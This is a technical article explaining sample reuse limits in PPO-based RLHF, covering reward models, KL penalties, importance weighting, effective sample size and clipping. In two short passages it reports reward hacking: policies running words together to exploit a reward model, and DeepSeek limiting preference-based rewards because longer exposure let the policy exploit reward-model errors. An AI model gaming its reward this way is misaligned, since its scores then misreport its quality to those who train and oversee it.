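# Limits on sample reuse in PPO-based RLHF and their effect on training efficiency

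## How PPO-based RLHF generates and uses its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It first learns from web text which continuations are likely, and RLHF then raises the probability of responses that people prefer. The early large RLHF systems did this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

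PPO-based RLHF uses an unusually large amount of data, which the model generates as it trains. The model answers a batch of prompts, another model scores the answers, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The program then discards the answers and generates new ones. Critics consider this wasteful and prefer methods that learn from a stored dataset. Whether they are right depends on what data the loop produces, which parts of it become outdated, and why.

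### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later work follows it. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.

Next came the reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model to score the preferred response of each pair higher. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

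$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction of 50% that a labeler prefers the first response; a lead of one point amounts to 73%, and a lead of two to 88%.

The last stage is PPO against that reward model, which stands in for the labelers because people cannot give enough feedback before every round of optimisation (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*). InstructGPT's PPO stage used 256,000 responses. The reward model only roughly predicts labelers' preferences, however. When Ouyang's team trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so part of that error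 is disagreement between people.

### The objective and its penalty

In PPO's vocabulary the language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. PPO-based RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

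The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from a set $D$. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which PPO starts. The divergence is estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A divergence of 10 over a 50-token response means that the policy makes each sampled token about 1.2 times as probable, on average, as the reference model does. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, so at $\beta = 0.05$ a divergence of 10 subtracts half a point of reward.

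Both terms are averages over what the current policy writes, so both change meaning a little every time the policy changes.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, saw policies drift away from such text while reproducing OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts. Two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model reached divergences of roughly 50 and 85. With $\beta$ set to 0.05, the penalty should have subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet both runs still ended with a higher total reward. Their summaries ran words together without spaces, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The penalty evidently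 discourages this kind of exploitation but doesn't rule it out.

### Four models

Running PPO on this objective takes four models.

| Model | What it computes | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Next-token probabilities; it generates the responses | The fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Reference model | Probabilities of the same tokens, for the penalty | The fine-tuned model | No |
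| Reward model | One score for a complete response | Trained on human comparisons | No |
| Value model | A forecast, at each token, of the reward still to come | A copy of the reward model | Yes |

The reward model scores finished responses, while the value model estimates from a partial response how good the finished one will be. PPO needs this estimate to assign credit to individual tokens. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model and is often about as large as the policy. However, Ouyang and colleagues used reward and value models of 6 billion parameters with all their policies, the largest of which had 175 billion. Larger reward and value models trained less stably and required much more compute.

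### One iteration

At the start of each iteration in InstructGPT, the training program draws a batch of 512 prompts, and the policy generates responses by sampling from its own probabilities. A rollout consists of a response, its token probabilities and its reward. The version of the model that generated the response is the rollout's behaviour policy. Generation is the slow part of the loop because it needs a pass through the network for every token.

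Scoring is quicker. As *HybridFlow* (2024), a description of an RLHF training system, sets out, the reward, reference and value models each need a single pass over the finished text. The program then assembles a reward for every token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

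with the reward model's score added at the final token only. If the policy gave some token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.15, then at $\beta=0.05$ the token carries a reward of about −0.035. Nearly all tokens carry small amounts like this, positive or negative, and the last one carries the verdict.

A verdict at the end does not show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each token: how much better that choice turned out than the value model expected at that point. The building block is the surprise at a single step,

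$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the forecast before the token and $V(s_{t+1})$ the forecast after it. Suppose the token above lifted the forecast from 2.0 to 2.6. Its surprise is 0.6 minus 0.035, or 0.565, and PPO has a reason to make it more probable. The full estimate adds in the surprises at later tokens, each discounted by a further factor $\lambda$ (0.95 in Huang and colleagues' runs). A low $\lambda$ leans on the value model's forecasts, which may be wrong. A high one leans on the actual outcome, which is noisy.

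The program updates the models only at this stage. For each token, it computes the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of that token divided by the behaviour policy's. It multiplies the ratio by the advantage, applies clipping (PPO's rule that removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set band), and takes a gradient step on the policy. It also updates the value model to bring its predictions closer to the observed returns.

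At the first step, the policy and the behaviour policy are the same model, so every ratio equals 1. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would break this equality. The equality holds only until the first update. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and passed over them once, so by the eighth minibatch the policy was seven updates away from the model that had written the text. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Strictly speaking, then, even ordinary PPO trains partly on data from earlier versions of the policy, though the data is only a few updates old.

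PPO then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. InstructGPT's training repeated this cycle about 500 times. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert contrasts this reliance on recent samples with algorithms that keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they repeatedly sample for training batches.

### What expires and what does not

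Three kinds of data pass through this system, and complaints about PPO's appetite for "samples" do not always separate them.

Prompts, the inputs to the policy, can be reused at any point in training because they do not depend on the policy's state. The policy generates a new response each time. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for its 256,000 responses, or roughly eight responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues generated a million responses from 116,722 prompts.

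Human comparisons take the most labour to produce. They are used to train the reward model before PPO starts, and InstructGPT's PPO prompts had no human labels. Running more PPO iterations therefore takes more computing time but does not in itself require more human judgements. Ordinary overfitting limits reuse of the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for one pass over the data because further passes quickly made it worse on held-out comparisons.

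Rollouts are the data that PPO discards. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the training stage receives each batch with its rewards, the reference model's log-probabilities, the policy's log-probabilities from the time of sampling and, where the algorithm uses them, advantages and value-model targets. The text does not change, and a frozen reward model would give it the same score later. Much of the rest goes out of date as training changes the policy. The KL penalties compare the reference model with the behaviour policy, which generated the text, and the advantages measure each token against that policy's expected return. Shen and colleagues note that implementations compute these quantities once, at generation time, and hold them fixed through every pass over the batch. Reusing the text is also a problem because it was sampled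 from the old policy, and the gradient requires samples from the current one.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on reusing rollouts comes from a related setup that differs from PPO-based RLHF in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. First, it uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which drops the value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses get a reward of 1 and two get 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Second, it uses verifiable rewards, which means a program checks the response instead of a reward model, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running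 code against tests.

GRPO and verifiable rewards can be used separately, though people often treat them as a package. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, while *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on openly documented training methods, used ordinary PPO, including a value model, with an answer checker that gave 10 points for a correct response and zero otherwise. The combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards became prominent with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained largely on mathematics, code and logic. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) report in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that RLHF still dominates where the aim is alignment with human preferences, and that verifiable rewards have brought large gains in reasoning.

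GRPO shares PPO's importance ratio, clipping and regular generation of fresh rollouts, which are the parts that matter most for sample reuse. DeepSeek-R1's training generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 minibatches and made one pass over them before generating more. InstructGPT used the same procedure with smaller batches. Findings about how ratios behave as the policy moves away from the one that generated the rollouts therefore have a fair chance of applying to PPO with a reward model. One complication is that PPO also uses a value model, which GRPO lacks, and its predictions become outdated as the policy changes.

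The two settings differ most in their rewards. A checker applies the same standard throughout training, but a learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and the policy's responses keep changing. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the current policy, and its iterative variant retrains the reward model on newly sampled responses mixed with 10% historical data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model at every step, so even the score stored with a rollout becomes outdated. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned rewards for R1's reasoning tasks. For general helpfulness and safety, where they had no checker, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer exposure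 could lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

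## Why the gradient needs samples from the current model

PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it changes the policy's parameters in the direction of higher average reward, called the gradient. That average is taken over the responses the current policy writes, so PPO cannot learn indefinitely from stored responses.

### From average reward to a gradient

Take a single prompt $x$, and set the KL penalty aside for the moment. The policy's average reward is

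$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where the sum covers every possible response $y$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$. Changing the parameters changes $J$ only by moving probability from some responses to others, so

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

No computer can add this up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Sampling can estimate an average over a set that large, but this sum isn't yet an average, because its terms carry no probabilities. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is the chain rule for logarithms rearranged, puts them in:

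$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The training program can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by drawing responses from the policy, multiplying each reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and averaging the results. Lambert describes the log-probability gradient as the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. This estimator, known as REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and PPO builds on it.

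Old samples break the last step. In the sum, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ says how much each response counts. Sampling from the current policy applies these weights automatically, since a response with probability 0.3 turns up in 30% of draws. If an older policy $\mu$ wrote the responses, they turn up with the frequencies of $\mu$ instead, and the average converges to

$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

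This is the gradient of a different objective, the reward-weighted log-likelihood of the old responses. Following it makes the policy imitate the old batch, more strongly where the reward was higher. A larger old batch only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

Supervised learning does not have this problem because its dataset does not depend on the model's parameters. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning structurally harder because the policy changes the distribution of the data it learns from.

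### On-policy, off-policy and offline

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines training as on-policy when the policy being updated is the same one that sampled the responses. Training is off-policy when the two differ, even if the responses came from an earlier version of the same model. The terms therefore describe an update together with its data, and one algorithm can include both kinds of update. The first of InstructGPT's eight updates per batch was on-policy, and the other seven were off-policy.

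In offline training, the model learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new responses. Training becomes off-policy as soon as the policy moves away from whatever produced the dataset. Off-policy training isn't always offline, though, because a model that keeps generating new responses can still train on slightly old ones.

Exactly on-policy data is rarer than the definition suggests. Most large systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical. Zheng and colleagues therefore split a token's importance ratio into two factors, one for this numerical discrepancy and one for staleness. The mathematics below treats both mismatches the same way because it depends only on whether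 the distribution that produced the text matches the one in the gradient.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$, and produces the better response with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, which was 0.5 for the old policy and is 0.8 for the current one.

| Response | Reward | Old probability | Current probability | Gradient of current log-probability |
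|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $1-p=0.2$ |
| Worse | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $-p=-0.8$ |

The average reward is $2p+(1-p)=1+p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)=0.16$. Fresh samples give the same number on average:

$$0.8\times2\times0.2\;-\;0.2\times1\times0.8=0.16.$$

With old samples, each response turns up half the time:

$$0.5\times2\times0.2\;-\;0.5\times1\times0.8=-0.20.$$

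The gradient computed from the old batch has the wrong sign, so an update would make the better response less likely, even though every reward in the batch is accurate.

Old samples appear in equal numbers and carry rewards of 2 and 1, so a policy trained to imitate them in proportion to reward settles at $p=2/3$. The current policy is already above that point, so the uncorrected gradient lowers $p$. If $p$ were below 2/3, the gradient would have the right sign. Uncorrected old data can therefore look harmless early in training and do damage later, once the policy has improved.

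### Why subtracting a constant stops being harmless

Policy-gradient implementations almost always subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the group's average reward in GRPO or the value model's prediction in PPO.

On-policy, the choice of constant has no effect on the average gradient. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0,$$

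and multiplying zero by any constant leaves zero. *KL for a KL* (2026), a paper on training one model to match another's probabilities, writes out the same proof token by token. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy and changes nothing else. The identity also brings the KL penalty back into the derivation. The penalty contains $\log\pi_\theta$ and so depends on the parameters, but differentiating it directly adds only a multiple of this same zero. PPO-based RLHF can therefore treat the penalty as part of the reward.

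Under the old policy, the sum isn't zero. In the example it is $0.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.8=-0.3$, so subtracting a constant $b$ from both rewards changes the uncorrected estimate from $-0.20$ to $-0.20+0.3b$. Subtracting 1 gives $+0.10$, and subtracting 1.5, the old policy's average reward, gives $+0.25$. Subtracting 1.2 gives the correct value, 0.16, but choosing that constant requires already knowing the answer. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that the baseline cannot be chosen freely in off-policy training with a KL penalty.

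The wrong sign in the example therefore depends on using raw rewards. Subtracting 1.5 from each reward would correct the sign, but the gradient would still have the wrong size. With rewards of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, the uncorrected gradient equals 0.25 at every value of $p$, whereas the true gradient shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches its best behaviour. At $p=0.99$ the true gradient is about 0.01, so the one computed from the old batch is about 25 times too large.

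Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe repeated optimisation of the plain policy-gradient loss on one batch as "not well-justified", and say that in practice it often caused "destructively large policy updates". On seven simulated robotics tasks, it did about as badly as, or worse than, a variant with unrestricted importance ratios. That variant averaged −0.39 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, though the average was negative because of one task. The policies were small control networks, so the scores don't transfer to language models, but the mechanism does.

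### Importance weighting

Statistics has a standard remedy for samples from the wrong distribution. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. It raises the weight of responses that the current policy writes more often than the old one did, and lowers the weight of the rest. The better response in the example gets $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and the worse one $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The old batch now gives

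$$0.5\times1.6\times2\times0.2\;-\;0.5\times0.4\times1\times0.8=0.16,$$

which is the true gradient. Constants are harmless again too, because the weighted sum of log-probability gradients is $0.5\times1.6\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.8=0$.

The ratio is also cheap to compute, since it needs only the current policy's probabilities for a text that already exists.

The correction works only if the old policy gives some probability to every response that the current policy might write and that affects the gradient. Suppose the old policy never wrote the better response. Every sample is then the worse one, with weight $0.2/1$, so the weighted estimate is $0.2\times1\times(-0.8)=-0.16$, and more old data would not correct it.

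A language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so the condition formally holds unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. But a tiny probability helps little in a finite batch. If the old policy gave the better response a probability of 0.001, about 60% of batches of 512 would not contain it, and each copy in the other batches would have a weight of 800. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible batches, but each update uses only one batch, and the estimate from that batch can be far off.

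The program also has to know the probabilities the old policy actually used when sampling. Fakoor and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They changed the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random, but the generation software recorded each token's probability before applying that change, so the importance ratios did not reflect the mismatch. With a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, GRPO's reward collapsed at temperatures of both 1.2 and 0.6. Their own method, which adapts to the measured ratios, collapsed only at 0.6. Each configuration ran only once, so the pattern of failures may be partly luck, but a correction computed from the wrong probabilities is not guaranteed to work.

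### Effective sample size

Importance weighting removes the bias and adds noise, because a few heavily weighted responses can dominate a batch. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, describe it as the number of samples from the current policy that would serve as well as the weighted old ones. For $N$ responses with weights $w_i$, it is

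$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is $N$. If 511 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch of 512 is equivalent to about 36 equally weighted responses. Importance weights average 1 over the old policy's samples, so for large batches the effective fraction is $1/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$. With the example's weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the fraction is 74%, a modest loss given that the policy's probability for one response has moved from 0.5 to 0.8.

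### Why long responses defeat the correction

Real responses consist of many tokens, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Its importance ratio is therefore a product as well:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Small per-token changes compound over the length of a response. If each token has become 1% more likely, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 2.7 at 100 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000.

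In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, so much of this cancels. What survives is easiest to see in logarithms, where the product turns into a sum. Assume that the log-ratios of the $T$ tokens are independent and normally distributed, each with variance $s^2$. The response's log-ratio is then normal with variance $Ts^2$. For a normal variable $X$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of $e^X$ is $e^{m+v/2}$ and the average of $e^{2X}$ is $e^{2m+2v}$. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the effective fraction:

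$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=e^{-Ts^2}.$$

When $s=0.05$, a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. The effective fraction is then 78% at 100 tokens, 37% at 400, and 0.7% at 2,000. At 2,000 tokens, a batch of 512 responses has an effective size of between three and four responses. The median response has a weight of 0.08, and about 1.3% of the responses account for half of the total weight.

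The normality assumption matters little. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive the variance from independence alone in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. If the average squared deviation of a token's ratio from 1 is $\chi^2$ at every position, their result gives an effective fraction of $(1+\chi^2)^{-T}$. Setting $\chi^2=0.0025$, which corresponds to $s=0.05$, again gives 37% at 400 tokens.

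Independence is a stronger assumption, but part of it always holds. The ratio for a token, averaged over the old policy's choices, is exactly 1 whatever text precedes it. Earlier ratios therefore don't change the next one's expected value, but they can help predict how far from 1 it is likely to fall, because some responses contain many uncertain choices and others are nearly predetermined. This variation between responses tends to make the true fraction lower than the formula's estimate.

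Even without either assumption, the effective fraction cannot exceed $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one over the whole response. In the normal case $D$ equals $Ts^2/2$, so this looser limit is 8% at 2,000 tokens, compared with the formula's 0.7%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar exponential decay for a replay buffer.

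### What measured ratios look like

Zhang and colleagues checked how the spread grows with length by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems that it could solve with the help of Python code, in responses of up to 8,000 tokens. They measured the standard deviation of the accumulated log-ratio at each position $t$. At training steps 50, 100 and 150, the standard deviation closely followed a constant times $\sqrt{t}$, as the formula requires.

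Their clipping figures also give a rough estimate of $s$. Their method clips a token when the accumulated log-ratio at position $t$ falls outside the band from $-0.025\sqrt t$ to $+0.05\sqrt t$. It clipped 5–10% of tokens, regardless of their position in the response. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, $s$ is about 0.015, less than a third of the value in the illustration. The effective fraction would then be 91% at 400 tokens, 64% at 2,000 and 17% at 8,000.

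The figure of 0.7% at 2,000 tokens is therefore not fixed, and whole-response weights may be usable on fairly fresh data. But the margin is thin, because the exponent contains $s^2$ and a policy that had drifted three times as far would be back near the more pessimistic figures. The estimate also comes from the bulk of the distribution, while the effective sample size depends heavily on its extremes.

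Two other groups tracked effective sample size, both with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, mathematics problems and verifiable rewards. Piché and colleagues varied the number of updates between rounds of generation. With eight, the data stayed close to on-policy by this measure. With 16, and especially with 32, the effective sample size fell as training went on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained on rollouts ten updates old and computed the measure from whole-response weights. It declined and then collapsed, after which the policy moved sharply away from the one generating the rollouts and accuracy dropped. They take this as evidence that a few dominant responses cause the failure. That is plausible, but a policy that is starting to diverge also widens the spread of the ratios, so the order of events doesn't show which caused the other.

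*Advantage Matching* (2026) reports a related symptom in its training runs, where the average whole-response weight departs from 1, and attributes it to a mismatch between the policy being trained and the one that generated the text. But if the recorded probabilities were right, mismatch alone would leave the true average at 1. The departure suggests that the batches mostly missed the rare responses with very large weights, or that the recorded probabilities were inaccurate.

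None of these measurements comes from PPO with a learned reward model. The arithmetic still applies, because the ratio doesn't depend on the source of the reward or on whether there is a value model, but the value of $s$ does not carry over, because it depends on the learning rate and on how many updates separate the two policies. Response length also differs a great deal. Early RLHF work on summarisation produced texts of a few dozen tokens, and at 50 tokens even $s=0.05$ leaves 88% of the batch. Whole-response weighting becomes a serious problem with long reasoning.

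### Capping the weights

The simplest way to prevent huge weights is to cap them. In the two-response example, a cap of 1.2 lowers the better response's weight from 1.6 to 1.2. The estimate becomes $0.24-0.16=0.08$, half the true gradient. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence bound for GRPO-style methods in which one term grows with the average squared size of the gradient estimate, which capping reduces, and another grows with the bias, which capping increases.

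Capping also makes the estimate depend on constants added to the rewards again. With the cap at 1.2, subtracting $b$ from the rewards adds $0.04b$ to the estimate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the general form of this added term and finds that a positive baseline encourages the policy to keep raising the probability of responses already over the cap, while a negative one discourages it. Han and Hu propose instead estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted log-probability gradient, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward.

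### Per-token ratios

PPO and GRPO avoid this problem differently, by never multiplying the ratios together. Each token's term in the gradient is weighted only by that token's ratio, so a response of 2,000 tokens contributes 2,000 numbers close to 1 instead of one number that may be 0.08 or 50. At $s=0.05$, the effective sample size computed over tokens stays above 99% at any length. Fakoor and colleagues use this version of the measure and note that response length by itself does not lower it. A reported effective sample size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ratios were used to compute it. Single tokens can still cause trouble, since one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100.

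Weighting each token by its own ratio leaves a bias that isn't visible in the weights. The ratio corrects for how often the two policies would choose that token after the given text, but not for how often they would have written that text.

Suppose a policy picks one of two openings and then decides whether to add a worked example. The old policy used the openings equally often, and the current one uses the first 80% of the time. A worked example raises the reward by 1 after the first opening and lowers it by 2 after the second, and a single parameter controls the probability of adding one in both cases. Under the current policy, adding an example changes the reward by an average of $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$, so training should make examples more likely. In the old batch, the average is $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$. The per-token correction doesn't fix this, because the probability of adding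 an example has not changed and the ratio at that decision is therefore exactly 1. Weighting each sample by the ratio for its opening, 1.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, would restore the average of 0.4.

If the two cases had separate parameters, per-token ratios would only make the policy learn each case at the wrong speed. But language models use the same parameters for nearly everything they write, so the update can also be in the wrong direction.

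The text after each token also comes from the old policy. Han and Hu show that per-token ratios give an unbiased gradient for a substitute objective, in which the old policy generates the preceding text and the advantage measures how well the old policy would continue from there. In both PPO and GRPO, the advantage estimate depends on continuations that the old policy generated.

The substitute is still a good guide when the policies are close. Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and expand the product:

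$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

Dropping the products of two or more $\delta$s turns the whole-response objective into the per-token one, and the gradients of the two objectives are equal when the two policies are identical. The paper excludes methods with a value model, so its argument applies to PPO's ratios but not to errors in the value model's predictions.

The approximation requires the sum of the $\delta$s to be small, not just each $\delta$. If the changes are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt T$, which reaches 1 after 400 tokens at $s=0.05$. The corresponding variance, $Ts^2$, also determines the effective sample size. Per-token ratios keep this variance from producing noise, but it still determines how far the preceding text in the old batch can differ from what the current policy would write. The amount of bias depends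 on whether that difference matters for the reward, which can't be determined from the ratios alone.

As an intermediate choice, Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios only up to the token in question, which accounts for the preceding text without adding noise from later tokens. They prove that this is unbiased if the advantage depends only on the text so far. But their training runs use the reward of the finished response, so the estimate still depends on continuations sampled from the old policy. Another intermediate method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), takes the geometric mean of all the ratios in a response. This turns a product of 0.08 over 2,000 tokens into 0.999, which is numerically stable but no longer a valid importance weight.

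| Weight on a token | Text it corrects for | Spread in longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| That token's ratio (PPO, GRPO) | The token itself | Stays the same |
| Product of ratios up to the token | The token and everything before it | Grows with the token's position |
| Product over the whole response | The whole response | Grows with total length |
| Geometric mean over the response (GSPO) | None exactly | Shrinks |

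*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) examines the first row. Leaving out the ratio removes the noise it adds. The resulting bias is zero for fresh rollouts and grows with the distance between the policies, so leaving out the ratio is reasonable only for a program that keeps its rollouts fresh.

There is little evidence on how much accuracy is lost by leaving out the correction for the preceding text. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on four mathematics competitions, their method averaged 51.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%, and GRPO scored highest on one of the four competitions. Much of the gain at the larger size came from clipping limits that widen with position. With fixed limits, the product of ratios reached 55.7%,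 only about one point above GRPO's per-token ratios. On data this fresh, ignoring the preceding text seems to have reduced accuracy fairly little. PPO relies on the effect staying small, and uses clipping to discourage the policy from moving far from the one that generated the batch.

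## What PPO's clipping allows and what it does not

Generation is the slow part of PPO's loop, so it is useful to take more than one update from each batch. Schulman and colleagues wrote that doing this with the plain policy-gradient loss is unjustified and often destructive. PPO's clipping rule is their attempt to make repeated updates on the same batch safe.

### The clipped objective

Write $\rho_t$ for a token's importance ratio and $A_t$ for its advantage. PPO maximises

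$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT used $\epsilon=0.2$, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token that the behaviour policy generated with probability 0.10, the probability ratio can move above or below the clipping band, and the advantage can be positive or negative.

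| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

When a good token has become 30% more probable, the minimum is the clipped term. That term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens when a bad token has become 30% less probable.

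A good token can become less probable, or a bad token more probable, usually because updates for other tokens changed parameters that they share. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped objectives so that these tokens keep their full gradient. Without the minimum, a ratio outside the clipping band loses its gradient even when it needs correcting. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and got extremely poor results.

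Since every ratio starts at about 1, clipping does nothing on the first update from a batch and starts to matter at the second.

In the robotics comparison, having some restriction on policy updates mattered far more than its exact form. Unrestricted ratios averaged −0.39, while clipping averaged 0.82 at $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.76 at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.70 at $\epsilon=0.3$. The best alternative to clipping, a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy with an automatically adjusted coefficient, averaged 0.74.

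### Outside the band

Clipping sets a token's own gradient to zero but does not push its ratio back toward the band. A ratio that has left the band can therefore stay outside it or move further away.

PPO checks the ratio before each step, so a good token with a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and a large step could take the ratio to 1.5. The token's gradient then disappears, and its own term in the objective will not bring the ratio back. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the policy can move arbitrarily far beyond the band in this way, and irreversibly.

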